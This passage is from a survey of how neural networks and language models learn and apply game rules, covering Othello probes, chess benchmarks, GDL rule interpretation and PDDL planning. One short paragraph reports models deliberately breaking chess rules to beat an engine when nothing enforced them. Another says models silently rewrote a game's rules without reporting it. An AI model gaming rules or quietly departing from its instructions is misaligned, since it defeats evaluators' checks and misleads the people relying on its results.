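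Li and colleagues had to repeat their edits at several layers, because later layers can draw on unedited activity from earlier moves. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) argues that an ideal test would edit the activity for all the moves at one layer, so that no information about the old board could reach later layers. Still, the repeated edits specified only the colour of a disc, so the network itself probably computed which moves this made legal.

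Even when a network represents the board accurately, we also can't tell from the board alone which rules the network will apply. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on both ordinary Othello and a variant with a different capture rule. In one variant, only the two outermost discs of a captured line flip, and in another, captured discs are removed. A probe trained on one game could be used to edit the network's internal board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. The network thus shared most of its board representation between the games and handled the conflicts between them in a small part of its middle layers. By changing the activity there, Chawla and colleagues could switch which game's rules the network applied to an opening that was legal in both.

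### The same board by different routes

Two different sequences of moves can lead to the same Othello board with the same player to move. The legal continuations are then identical, so a network that tracks the board should treat the two sequences alike. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this fact in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to build a test that needs no probes.

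The researchers generated 1,000 random games and picked boards that at least two games had reached. For each pair of move sequences leading to the same board, they sampled 30 continuations from the network after the first sequence, using only moves with a probability above 1%. They then gave the network the second sequence followed by each continuation. The network failed for that pair if it assigned any move in any continuation a probability of 1% or less.

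A companion test used pairs of different boards. It measured how many of the distinctions the network drew between them were correct, and how many of the true distinctions it drew. Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained.

| Training | Same board treated alike | Distinctions that were correct | True distinctions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
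| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A model can make legal moves almost every time and still score poorly at distinguishing boards, because different boards often allow the same next move. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A player that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. But it would miss every true distinction between boards, since those appear only when a column fills up.

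However, the championship network's score of zero exaggerates its failure. When there are ten legal moves, a network trained on random games gives each about 10%, far above the 1% threshold. A network that imitates experts gives many legal moves a probability near 1%, so a small change can move one across the threshold. The test makes 1,200 comparisons, one for each move in 30 continuations of 40 moves, and a single disagreement counts as failure, so even a network that never moves illegally can fail.

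A second experiment avoids this problem. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each network's moves with randomly chosen legal ones and counted the games that stayed legal throughout.

| Moves replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random games | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

At a replacement rate of 1%, 34% of the championship network's games broke the rules. Only about 45% of 60-move games contain a replaced move at that rate, so about three in four of the games with a replaced move must have broken the rules. When no moves were replaced, all the network's games were legal, although its first choice was illegal 5.17% of the time in games between people. Playing its own first choices presumably keeps it in familiar positions, as in the chess networks trained on human games.

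Even good results on random games do not show that a network will use the board for other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), researchers gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and briefly retrained networks to predict it from the moves. A transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70 for giving the same label to games that reached the same board, while an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained networks were more likely to confuse two boards when the boards had the same legal moves. In a related test, a network of another design often produced a wrong board that had the right set of legal moves. Training a network to predict the next move seems to favour whatever helps predict legal moves over the board as a whole. These results concern how networks learn new tasks, so they do not contradict the evidence that OthelloGPT uses a board to play.

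### From 0.01% to one game in nine

Li and colleagues' figure of 0.01% describes a network that always picks its most probable move in games somebody else has played. Cao and colleagues instead let OthelloGPT generate 1,000 games by itself, choosing each move at random according to the network's probabilities. Of these games, 885 stayed legal through all 58 generated moves. If each move carried the same independent risk e, then (1 − e)⁵⁸ = 0.885, and

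e = 1 − 0.885^(1/58) ≈ 0.0021,

or about 0.2% per move. At 0.01% per move, 99.4% of the games would have stayed legal.

Most of this twentyfold difference probably comes from how the move is chosen. An illegal move with a probability of 0.1% is almost never the most probable move, but sampling picks it once in a thousand times. Unfamiliar positions are a less likely cause, because games sampled from this network closely resemble the random games it was trained on.

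The 7.1% risk that Cao and colleagues report for move 58 is cumulative over all the moves so far, according to their paper's appendix, so it is consistent with the average of 0.2%. The main text describes it instead as the probability of an illegal move at that point. The figure is lower than the 11.5% of games that broke a rule, probably because it averages only over games that are still legal.

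### Detecting an illegal move from inside the network

Cao and colleagues also asked whether the network's activity reveals that a move was illegal. They divided their three kinds of violation into six categories, ordered by how much of the board one must examine to recognise them:

- a square that holds the player's own disc
- a square that holds an opposing disc
- an empty square with no disc next to it
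- an empty square next to the player's own discs only
- an empty square next to an opposing disc, but with no line to capture
- a move that would be legal only for the opponent

The experiment isolates the effect of a single illegal move by splitting each of 3,923 games at one move into up to nine branches: the move played, two other legal moves, and one illegal move from each available category. The moves before and after the split are the same in every branch, so any difference in the network's activity must come from that one move. The second alternative legal move is included to measure how much two legal branches differ. The later moves come from the original game, however, and may make no sense on the altered board.

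A linear probe trained on labelled examples distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random illegal move a higher illegality score than a random legal one, was 0.94; random guessing would give 0.5. A version that also classified the type of violation was 78% accurate. It was worst at recognising moves onto occupied squares, which break the simplest rule.

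The second detector needs no labelled illegal moves. It measures how far the network's activity shifts from one move to the next and compares this with the usual shift at that stage of a legal game. Unusually small shifts tend to follow illegal moves. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.68, which rose to 0.75 when the activity first passed through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses it as a small number of active features. The detector needs several later moves to classify a move, so it could not block an illegal one in time.

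The detector would also raise far too many false alarms. At the threshold Cao and colleagues chose, the basic version caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 37% of the legal moves used for comparison. About 21 of every 10,000 moves sampled from OthelloGPT would be illegal. At these rates, the detector would catch about 14 of them and flag nearly 3,700 legal moves.

The experimenters tested both detectors on illegal moves that they had inserted at random. OthelloGPT would have given most of these moves almost no probability, so its move probabilities would probably have identified them more reliably than either detector. Illegal moves that OthelloGPT generates itself are harder to detect, because whatever led the network to generate one may also make its activity look normal afterwards. A more informative test would use the 115 sampled games in which OthelloGPT itself generated illegal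 moves.

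## Language models playing chess in benchmarks and public matches

Unlike the chess and Othello networks, language models have probably been trained on many descriptions of the rules of chess, so researchers who test them at chess seldom state the rules in the prompt. *ChessArena* includes a six-line reminder of how the pieces move, but leaves out check, castling and en passant.

In such a test, a model can produce a legal move from memory as well as by applying the rules. After 1. e4 c5, it can play Nf3 because that move appears in countless games, without working out where the knight can go. Forty moves later, the position has probably never occurred before, so the model has to work out where the pieces stand, how they may move and whether its king would be under attack. A chess match contains both kinds of position, so a model's overall rate of illegal moves doesn't measure either ability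 alone.

### How models lose to a random opponent

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 language models play 30 games each as Black against an opponent that played random legal moves. At each turn, the model could look at the board, ask for the legal moves, or make a move in UCI notation. It did not see the earlier moves. A model lost the game if it made three attempts without giving a valid action, or went ten rounds of conversation with the harness without making a move.

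The table shows how the games ended for the 44 models that scored above zero. Reasoning models are trained to write out their working at length before they answer.

| How the game ended | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Model lost through invalid answers or too many rounds | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Random opponent gave checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Model gave checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |

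Almost none of the losses came from poor play. Another 35 models scored zero, and all their games ended in the same kind of failure. Most of them ran out of attempts, but Claude 3 Haiku lost 90% of its games by running out of rounds. Models that ran out of rounds typically requested the board and the list repeatedly.

All these models date from 2023 to spring 2025, and the best of them had no such trouble. OpenAI's o3, at medium reasoning effort, won all 30 of its games. But models that followed the instructions did not always play well. GPT-4 Turbo never lost through invalid answers, but 93% of its games reached the limit of 100 moves a side without a result.

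An answer was invalid if it was an illegal move or if the harness found no action in it. For every 1,000 moves, the models averaged 75 illegal moves and 123 replies with no recognisable action. They played illegal moves even though they could request the list of legal moves at any time, and sometimes just after receiving it. Kolasani and colleagues conclude that most failures came from models that could not call the tools correctly. The higher rate of replies with no recognisable action supports this, but the number of lost games cannot confirm it, because three invalid answers of either kind ended a game.

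Another of their experiments suggests that some models played better chess than their scores indicate. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 32.3% when it played alone, with a draw counting as half a win. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write the final answer after reading suggestions from DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini. The score rose to 62.9%, and no game ended early. GPT-4.1 scored only 43.8% alone and GPT-4.1 mini 30.4%, so DeepSeek-R1 was probably suggesting good moves that it could not submit in the required form.

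### Playing with and without a list of legal moves

*ChessArena* measures the effect of a list of legal moves more directly. Its models, all from 2025 or earlier, played one another with the list in some games and without it in others. In most games they received the last ten moves and the current position as a FEN line. In blindfold games they received only the moves, as a running conversation. After an unusable answer, a model had five retries before it forfeited.

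The next table gives shares of all answers, including retries, except in the last column, which leaves out the unreadable answers. GPT-4.1 played in "Blitz" mode, which allows models without special reasoning training to think briefly before moving.

| Model | List supplied | Unreadable | Illegal | Illegal, of readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 5.0% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 9.8% | 18.4% | 20.4% |
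| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | Yes | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | No | 16.9% | 8.7% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 31.8% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 38.5% | 9.2% | 15.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, blindfold | Yes | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, blindfold | No | 1.4% | 24.7% | 25.1% |

Without the list of legal moves, GPT-4.1 made illegal moves more than ten times as often. Unreadable answers became more common for every model in the table, perhaps because some models ran out of space working out which moves were legal. If so, the illegal-move rate alone understates how much the list helped.

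The few illegal moves that models made when given a list of legal moves are a different kind of error, because a model could have avoided them by choosing from the list, without knowing any rules.

The games with and without the list had different opponents and positions. A separate test removed this difference by giving every model the same 1,000 positions and asking for one move in each. The table shows how often that move was legal.

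| Model | Board and list | Board only | Moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 99.8% | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% | 68.4% | 77.3% |

The models are within three percentage points of each other when given the list, but range from 68.4% to 98.0% when given only the board. A benchmark that supplies the list therefore hides most of the difference in how well they apply the rules.

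The last column is harder to explain. The four reasoning models did worse when they had to work out the position from the moves, as expected, but GPT-4.1 did about as well as before, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. The researchers read the answers and found that DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao had tried to rebuild the board step by step, which was especially hard after long games. GPT-4.1 had mostly reacted to the opponent's last move, which the researchers describe as closer to guessing. Claude seemed to reconstruct the board without writing much down.

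When GPT-4.1 guessed moves without seeing the board, they were legal about as often as when it could see the board, but they were worse. It chose one of the three best moves, as ranked by the chess engine Stockfish, in 29.3% of positions with the board and 20.2% without it. A model can evidently make legal moves about 70% of the time without carefully tracking the position.

The test's figures may also leave out some unreadable answers. In actual games without a list, more than half of o3's answers were unreadable, and 96.7% of the readable ones were legal. In the test, 98.0% of its answers were legal, which is close to the figure for readable answers in games. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the same pattern, with 85.5% of its answers legal in the test and 85.0% of its readable answers legal in games.

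Of all 1,218 games on the platform, 31.1% ended because a player ran out of retries and 25.2% ended in checkmate. The rest were draws. The list also affected the ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated 1819 with it and 1616 without it, while GPT-4.1 was rated 1686 with it and 1623 without it. A player that chose legal moves at random was rated 1524. DeepSeek-V3 ranked just above that player with the list and just below it without the list, although the margins of error overlap.

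### Kaggle Game Arena

Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, opened Game Arena in August 2025 with a knockout chess exhibition between eight language models. OpenAI's o3 won, beating xAI's Grok 4 in the final. In the first round, Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, forfeited all four games against o3 because it repeatedly failed to produce a legal move. None of those games lasted more than eight moves.

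The platform's technical report, published in September 2026, covers a much larger competition. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had 11 models play each other, with 40 games per pair. They prompted each model to play its strongest move and said the move must be legal, but they did not state the rules or list the legal moves. A model had four attempts at each turn. The table gives the average number of retries per game for some of the models.

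| Model | Retries per game |
|---|---|
| Best Gemini 3 model | Below 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Usually well below 1 |
| Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, o3 | About 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 | Above 5, often above 10 |

The table covers models available in February 2026, some of which were already older by then. It shows large differences between models of the same period, but not what the best models of late 2026 can do, because stronger models have appeared since. The counts include badly formatted answers as well as illegal moves, and they vary with the strength of the opponent.

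A model that needs fewer retries is not always the stronger player. GPT-5.2 generally needed fewer retries than o3 but had a lower rating, 933 compared with 1009. The two Gemini 3 models had the highest ratings, 1325 and 1297.

In games with many retries, few of the retries came in the opening, which the models probably played from memory. The models almost always chose the Sicilian Defence, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a second competition in which each game began from one of 20 popular openings. The retries still came mostly in the middle and late stages. However, each of these openings fixed only one move per side and is common in recorded games, so the models could still rely on memory. Positions unlike those in recorded games provide a stricter test.

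A frequent error was proposing a move that left the model's own king in check. The chess networks made the same error, and for some of them the cause was a lack of training examples. A language model's training data almost certainly includes the rule that a king in check must escape, so the error more likely comes from failing to detect the check or to account for every enemy piece that could attack the king after the move.

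### How the harness changes the result

The number of retries a harness allows strongly affects how many games end in forfeits. The table shows the share of games a model would forfeit if it played 40 moves per game and the harness rejected each attempt with the same probability, independently of the others. Kolasani and colleagues allow three attempts, Game Arena four and *ChessArena* six.

| Rejected attempts | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 4 attempts | 6 attempts |
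|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18.2% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 5% | 87.1% | 0.5% | 0.025% | below 0.001% |
| 20% | 99.99% | 27.5% | 6.2% | 0.26% |

In a game of this length, a rejection rate of 20% means ten retries, and a rate of 0.5% means about 0.2. With only one attempt per move, a model that needs ten retries per game would forfeit almost every game, but under Game Arena's rule it would finish more than nine in ten. Actual forfeits are probably more common than the table suggests, because a model may repeat its mistake.

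The feedback a harness gives after rejecting a move also matters. Game Arena's harness gives no details, while the one used by Kolasani and colleagues repeats the rejected move and adds the position in FEN, which gives the model a second description of the board.

Harnesses also differ in how strictly they parse an answer. Game Arena accepts slightly faulty SAN, such as a move without the symbol for check. UCI notation is less ambiguous.

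Kolasani and colleagues tested some of these choices by changing the harness for two models, each set to low reasoning effort. The table gives the scores over 30 games against the random opponent.

| What the harness provides | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Board drawn with chess symbols, list on request | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board drawn with letters, list on request | 63.3% | 88.3% |
| Board and list in every prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |
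| Board in FEN, list on request | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| Board in FEN, no list | 36.7% | 86.7% |

Board notation affected o4-mini's score more than the list did. Switching from chess symbols to FEN raised the score by 21.7 points, while removing the list lowered it by 8.3. Grok 3 Mini's score hardly changed with the notation but fell by 26.6 points without the list. With 30 games per setting, the 8.3-point drop could easily be due to chance, but the 26.6-point drop is unlikely to be.

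Comparing these scores can also mislead when two things change at once. The main text of *LLM CHESS* reports that o4-mini improved by more than ten points without the list. That figure compares the table's last row with its first, so it also includes the benefit of FEN. The appendix makes the proper comparison, between the last two rows.

How a benchmark scores time-outs can change a model's result considerably. Kolasani and colleagues state that a time-out counted as a loss when a model played against a chess engine. At high reasoning effort, o4-mini timed out in 8 of 30 games against the engine's second-weakest setting. But its published score of 56.8% covers only the other 22 games. If the time-outs had counted as losses, the score would have been about 42%.

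### Asking about the rules directly

Questions about legal moves can test knowledge of the rules separately from the rest of the game. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) contains 3,500 chess questions, including 1,100 about the rules and the position, divided equally among 11 tasks. These tasks include listing every legal move in a position or for one piece, identifying which piece is giving check, finding the moves that would give check, and giving the exact FEN line after a sequence of up to 15 moves.

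When a question had several correct items, Wen and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it listed exactly those items. The models could not use tools or run code. In October 2025, GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort answered 97% of the rule and position questions correctly. The 3% it missed is about 33 questions. If these were all in one task, GPT-5 would have missed a third of that task's questions, so the high average could hide a specific weakness.

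Some of the answers marked as correct also contradict the rules of chess. Wen and colleagues treat a pinned piece as unable to capture anything, but a pinned rook may legally capture the rook that pins it. A model that applied the real rule in such a position would be marked wrong.

GPT-5 still made mistakes about the rules on harder questions. Its wrong answers included misplaced knights, pieces that did not exist and false claims about which moves were legal. It could answer most direct questions about the rules but sometimes failed to apply them while calculating a line of play. It scored 79.3% overall when it reasoned before answering and 44.0% when it did not.

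Misreading the board explains part of the difficulty, at least for weaker models. When Wen and colleagues added a plain list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall score rose from 24.1% to 31.0%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose from 14.5% to 23.5%. One of the 50 tasks is to produce this list, but that task could account for at most 2.9 points of the gain. The rest must have come from questions that used the position for something else.

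*ChessArena* includes a similar test, in which the model must identify the piece on a given square and list its legal moves. The researchers gave this test to GPT-4.1 and to a much smaller model, a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained on chess. They trained it first on chess discussions and other models' explanations of good moves, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correctly formatted answers, legal moves and strong moves.

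| Measure | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-8B before training | Qwen3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the piece correctly | 98.0% | 36.0% | 79.0% |
| Listed moves that were legal | 89.3% | 14.1% | 52.6% |
| Legal moves that it listed | 92.1% | 18.8% | 50.1% |
| Chose a legal move, no list supplied | 71.6% | 9.8% | 87.6% |

After training, the small model chose a legal move more often than GPT-4.1 did, but it was much worse at saying which moves were legal. The training rewarded the model for finding one legal move, which is all a player needs, but did not train it to list the moves of a given piece. A model's rate of legal play and its score on rule questions are therefore only weak evidence of each other.

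### Breaking the rules by choice

In all these matches the harness rejects illegal moves, so a model gains nothing by proposing one. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some models playing against a strong chess engine deliberately broke the rules to win when nothing enforced them. A similar case followed in 2026 in the strategy game StarCraft. Illegal-move rates do not measure this behaviour, so a model that never makes an illegal move under a strict referee might still break the rules without one.

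## Language models asked to apply formal rules

In the chess matches, models that made illegal moves had usually not been given the full rules. In February 2026, Świechowski and colleagues published the most direct test so far of language models given the complete rules. They gave four models game descriptions written in the Game Description Language (GDL) and compared the models' answers with those of an exact interpreter.

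### Thirty-five games and four tasks

The researchers began with 86 game descriptions from public collections at Stanford and Dresden and ran a trial in which models predicted the next position. They took the top ten games on each of five measures, such as the size of the positions, how much each move changes them, and how well or badly the models had done in the trial. Removing duplicates left 35 games, including chess, Connect Four, several versions of checkers and Othello, a Rubik's cube puzzle and a three-player Pac-Man. The averages are therefore based on games chosen partly because they were extreme on these measures.

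The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model faced four tasks:

- **Next state:** given a position and every player's move, write the next position.
- **Legal moves:** given a position, list every legal move for every player.
- **State after several moves:** given only the description and a sequence of moves, write the position they lead to from the start of the game.
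- **Own moves:** choose a sequence of legal moves from the start and write the resulting position.

The prompt contained the whole description, no worked examples, and an instruction to reply only with the data requested. The scores for single games are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that each task had 20 test cases per game.

For the next-state and legal-moves tasks, the model receives the current position as a list of facts, so it does not have to track the game. None of the tasks requires strategy, and the rules are given in formal notation rather than in prose that might be ambiguous, so the model only has to apply them as a program interpreter would.

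### How often the answers were exactly right

The table gives exact-set scores, averaged over the 35 games. The last two rows are for sequences of five moves.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| Legal moves | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| State after five moves | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Five moves of its own | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

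Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors in listing legal moves were concentrated in a few games. It listed them perfectly in every test for 23 of the 35 games, and scored below 50% in only six. Three of these were versions of Othello or Reversi, where it scored 25 to 45% and GPT-OSS scored 55 to 85%. Another was chess, where only 15% of its lists were exact, although their average Jaccard index was 0.783. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS never produced an exact list in chess.

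The Jaccard index falls when a list omits legal moves as well as when it includes illegal ones, so these figures are not illegal-move rates. A list with 25 of a position's 30 legal moves and two illegal ones has an index of 25/32, or 0.78. A list with 25 of 32 legal moves and no illegal ones has the same index, even though a player choosing from it would never break a rule.

Overlap is even less informative for the next state, because most facts carry over from one position to the next. Only 15% of Llama's predicted chess positions were exact, even though their average Jaccard index was 0.973, a score that a model could almost match by copying the old position.

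### Why listing moves is harder than applying one

A model applying a move is given the action and works out what it changes, but a model listing the legal moves has to find the actions itself. The tic-tac-toe rule for placing a mark has two variables, the player and the square, so there are 18 combinations to check. Chess has thousands, and the description does not indicate when the list is complete.

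Errors also add up within a list. If a model had an independent 98% chance of judging each of 30 candidate moves correctly, it would get all 30 right only 55% of the time. Świechowski and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a position forms one coherent concept while each legal move is a separate one, but their experiment does not test it.

Research on planning gives better evidence. Planning problems can be written in a formal language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which an action is applicable, like a legal move in a game, if its preconditions hold. In *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) converted problems from 13 PDDL domains into prose and asked models either to list all the applicable actions or to state everything that one action changes. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 89% on the changes, but every model did very badly at listing applicable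 actions, even though nearly all the questions had fewer than ten to list. Copying the previous state cannot explain this gap, because a correct answer about changes includes only facts that become true or false.

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave smaller models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families the same kinds of question, and also multiple-choice versions of them.

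| Question | Model writes the answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions are applicable? | 15.5% | 78.8% |
| What does this action change? | 46.0% | 83.4% |

Giving the models answers to choose from removes most of the difference. Their main weakness was therefore in listing every applicable action, although guessing inflates the multiple-choice scores. Asking about each possible action separately would not reliably fix this, because the models were right only about 82% of the time when asked whether a single named action was applicable.

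### Leftover facts, bad syntax and diagonal moves

Świechowski and colleagues also examined the two Gemini models' mistakes. In two small versions of checkers, the starting position includes facts about the white squares, which the game never uses. No rule carries these facts forward, so they disappear after the first move, but the models often kept them.

This one misunderstanding had a large effect. When the prompt gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the position, it predicted the next state perfectly in both games, presumably because the white squares had already gone. When it had to start from the initial position, it scored 0% in both games after a single move. It could evidently apply the rules about moving pieces, but not the convention that a fact disappears unless a rule preserves it.

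Syntax had a similar effect in the game Battlebrushes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact-set score there was 5% after two moves, 30% after five and 90% after ten. This rise would be strange if the difficulty lay in tracking the game. At every length, the model's average Jaccard index equalled its exact-set score, so each answer was either completely correct or scored zero. The researchers report that the model repeatedly used invalid syntax in this game after identifying all the right facts. That fits the scores much better than their explanation for the low score after five moves, which is that early errors grow through the game's complex interactions.

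These three games account for much of the drop in score over longer sequences. Without them, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score after five moves would be 79.2% instead of 73.4%. A fault that recurs throughout a game also makes errors depend less on the number of moves. Across all 35 games, the model's score fell from 86.3% after one move to 70.3% after ten, a slower decline than an independent 4.4% risk of error at each move would produce.

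Battlebrushes is also the game in which the models proposed forbidden diagonal moves. Both Gemini models scored perfectly at listing its legal moves, so the diagonal moves must have come from the task in which they chose their own moves. A model can apparently derive a restriction when asked about it and still break it while playing.

### Rules the model supplied itself

The models made a revealing error on Farmers, a trading game whose description lacks two rules. As written, a player who buys or grows one commodity loses any others already held, because no rule carries them into the next position. The models answered as if the description included the missing rules, which its author had presumably intended. When Świechowski and colleagues later asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it identified the missing rules.

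A human reader might well make the same correction, because a player who lost a barn full of wheat by buying a sheep would suspect a misprint. The model's answer was probably closer to what the designer intended.

But the prompt asked for the exact next position, and GDL's closed-world assumption does not allow a charitable reading of the rules. Farmers is also playable as written, so an opponent or referee using the same file would disagree with the model about who owned what. A reader also can't always tell a mistake from an unusual rule. The 35 games include "suicide" versions of Connect Four and Othello, which reverse the usual aim, and a reader who took the reversal for a mistake would get the rules wrong.

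In this setting the answer was an error, made worse because the models did not report that they had departed from the rules as written. The repair method of He and colleagues also changes faulty descriptions, but it lists its edits so that a designer can accept or reject them. The models could not report their changes because the prompt forbade explanations. A fairer test of judgement would let the model apply the rules as written and add a note about the apparent omission. The researchers describe this problem in only one game, so its overall frequency is unknown.

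### Renaming everything in the rules

A model that reads a description containing "rook" and "capture" may draw on chess knowledge from its training. To measure this effect, Świechowski and colleagues replaced every name in the descriptions except GDL's own keywords, leaving the logic unchanged. For example, "cell" became "term12" in one version, "openvessel" in another and "AoinIj6" in a third. The table gives exact-set scores for the state after five moves.

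| Names in the description | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Numbered placeholders | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Dictionary words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro can clearly reason from rules whose names mean nothing to it. The researchers' description of the overall decline as mild fits only the Gemini models at best, since GPT-OSS lost about four-fifths of its score even with random strings. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference between the original names and random strings was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but with only 35 games, the test could easily miss a real loss of nine points.

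Replacing the original names with ordinary words hurt the performance of the Gemini models and GPT-OSS more than replacing them with random strings, probably because the words' everyday meanings interfere. Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat worse with numbered placeholders than with random strings, perhaps because the placeholders look alike, though this difference could be due to chance. Placeholders also hurt performance more as the sequence got longer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between original names and placeholders grew from 8.9 points after one move to 18.1 after ten.

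The decline does not measure how much the models had relied on recalling familiar games, because meaningful names also help a reader keep track of many symbols. Since the replacement covered constants, it presumably also removed the numbers on a board's rows and columns, so a model could no longer use the fact that 4 follows 3.

A model can still recognise a game after its names are changed. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, replaced the names in PDDL problems with random strings and read the reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model regularly recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Recognition seems to have helped little, since renaming reduced the number of problems solved by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the four domains the model recognised and from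 141 to 134 in the other four.

### When familiar symbols change their meaning

Rules that contradict a model's expectations are a harder test than renaming, which removes those expectations. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested models this way with a small programming language similar to C. Each prompt contained a program and formal rules for what every symbol does, and the model had to predict the variables' final values. In one version, familiar symbols exchanged meanings, so that "+" meant subtraction. In another, characters from a rare ancient script replaced the symbols.

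The table shows the share of correct answers with one of the two rule notations tested. Llama had instructions to reason step by step.

| Model and programs | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, written by people | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5 mini, written by people | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| o3-mini, written by people | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, written by people | 75% | 3% | 56% |
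| Gemini 2.5 Pro, long generated programs | 69% | 26% | 49% |

Most models had far more trouble with familiar symbols given new meanings than with symbols they had hardly seen. They had little difficulty reading the notation, since most scored close to 100% when matching single rules to English descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the swapped meanings almost perfectly in short programs but not in long ones.

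The first column is weak evidence of rule-following. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 93% of the short programs right even without any rules in the prompt, because it already knew what the symbols usually mean. Results on the original GDL descriptions of chess and checkers are weak evidence for the same reason.

In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and Srinivasa (2026) tested whether models could tell if a program is valid under the given rules and, if not, which rule it breaks. This task is closer to judging legality in games. They too found that models relied on what they had learned in training, did especially badly with altered rules, and got worse as programs became more complex.

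### Which descriptions cause failure

Świechowski and colleagues measured 40 features of each game and correlated them with each model's average exact-set score. Most of the best predictors were features of the rules that determine the next state. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score correlated most strongly with the depth of these rules, which is the length of the longest chain in which one rule depends on another (−0.53). Gemini 2.5 Flash's score correlated most strongly with the number of these rules (−0.60), and GPT-OSS's with the number of constant facts they use (−0.49). Llama did best in games such as Connect Four, where facts are only added (0.71).

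The researchers conclude that each model has its own bottleneck, but the evidence for this is weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation with the number of rules was −0.49, nearly as strong as its correlation with depth, and Flash's correlation with depth was −0.51. Longer descriptions also tend to be deeper. The chess description uses 102 rules to derive the next state, in chains up to four deep, while large tic-tac-toe uses four rules and no chains. The data also list zero rules for one version of Bomberman, which must be a mistake. A safer conclusion is that all four models did worse when the next state depended on many interacting rules.

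The strongest model's scores had almost no correlation with the number of facts in a position (0.05), compared with a correlation of −0.41 for GPT-OSS.

### Visible reasoning, newer models and code

The instruction to answer without explanation probably hurt Llama most, because it is not trained to reason at length before answering. In Thimmaiah and colleagues' programming test, Llama got 29% of the short programs right when it answered directly and 75% when it reasoned step by step. Its GDL scores may therefore reflect the prompt as much as its ability to apply rules.

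All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and later models handle formal rules much better. Corrêa and colleagues asked models to solve 360 new PDDL problems without tools. A checking program rejected any plan that included an action the rules did not allow at that point or that failed to reach the goal.

| Model | Solved, original names | Solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
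| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

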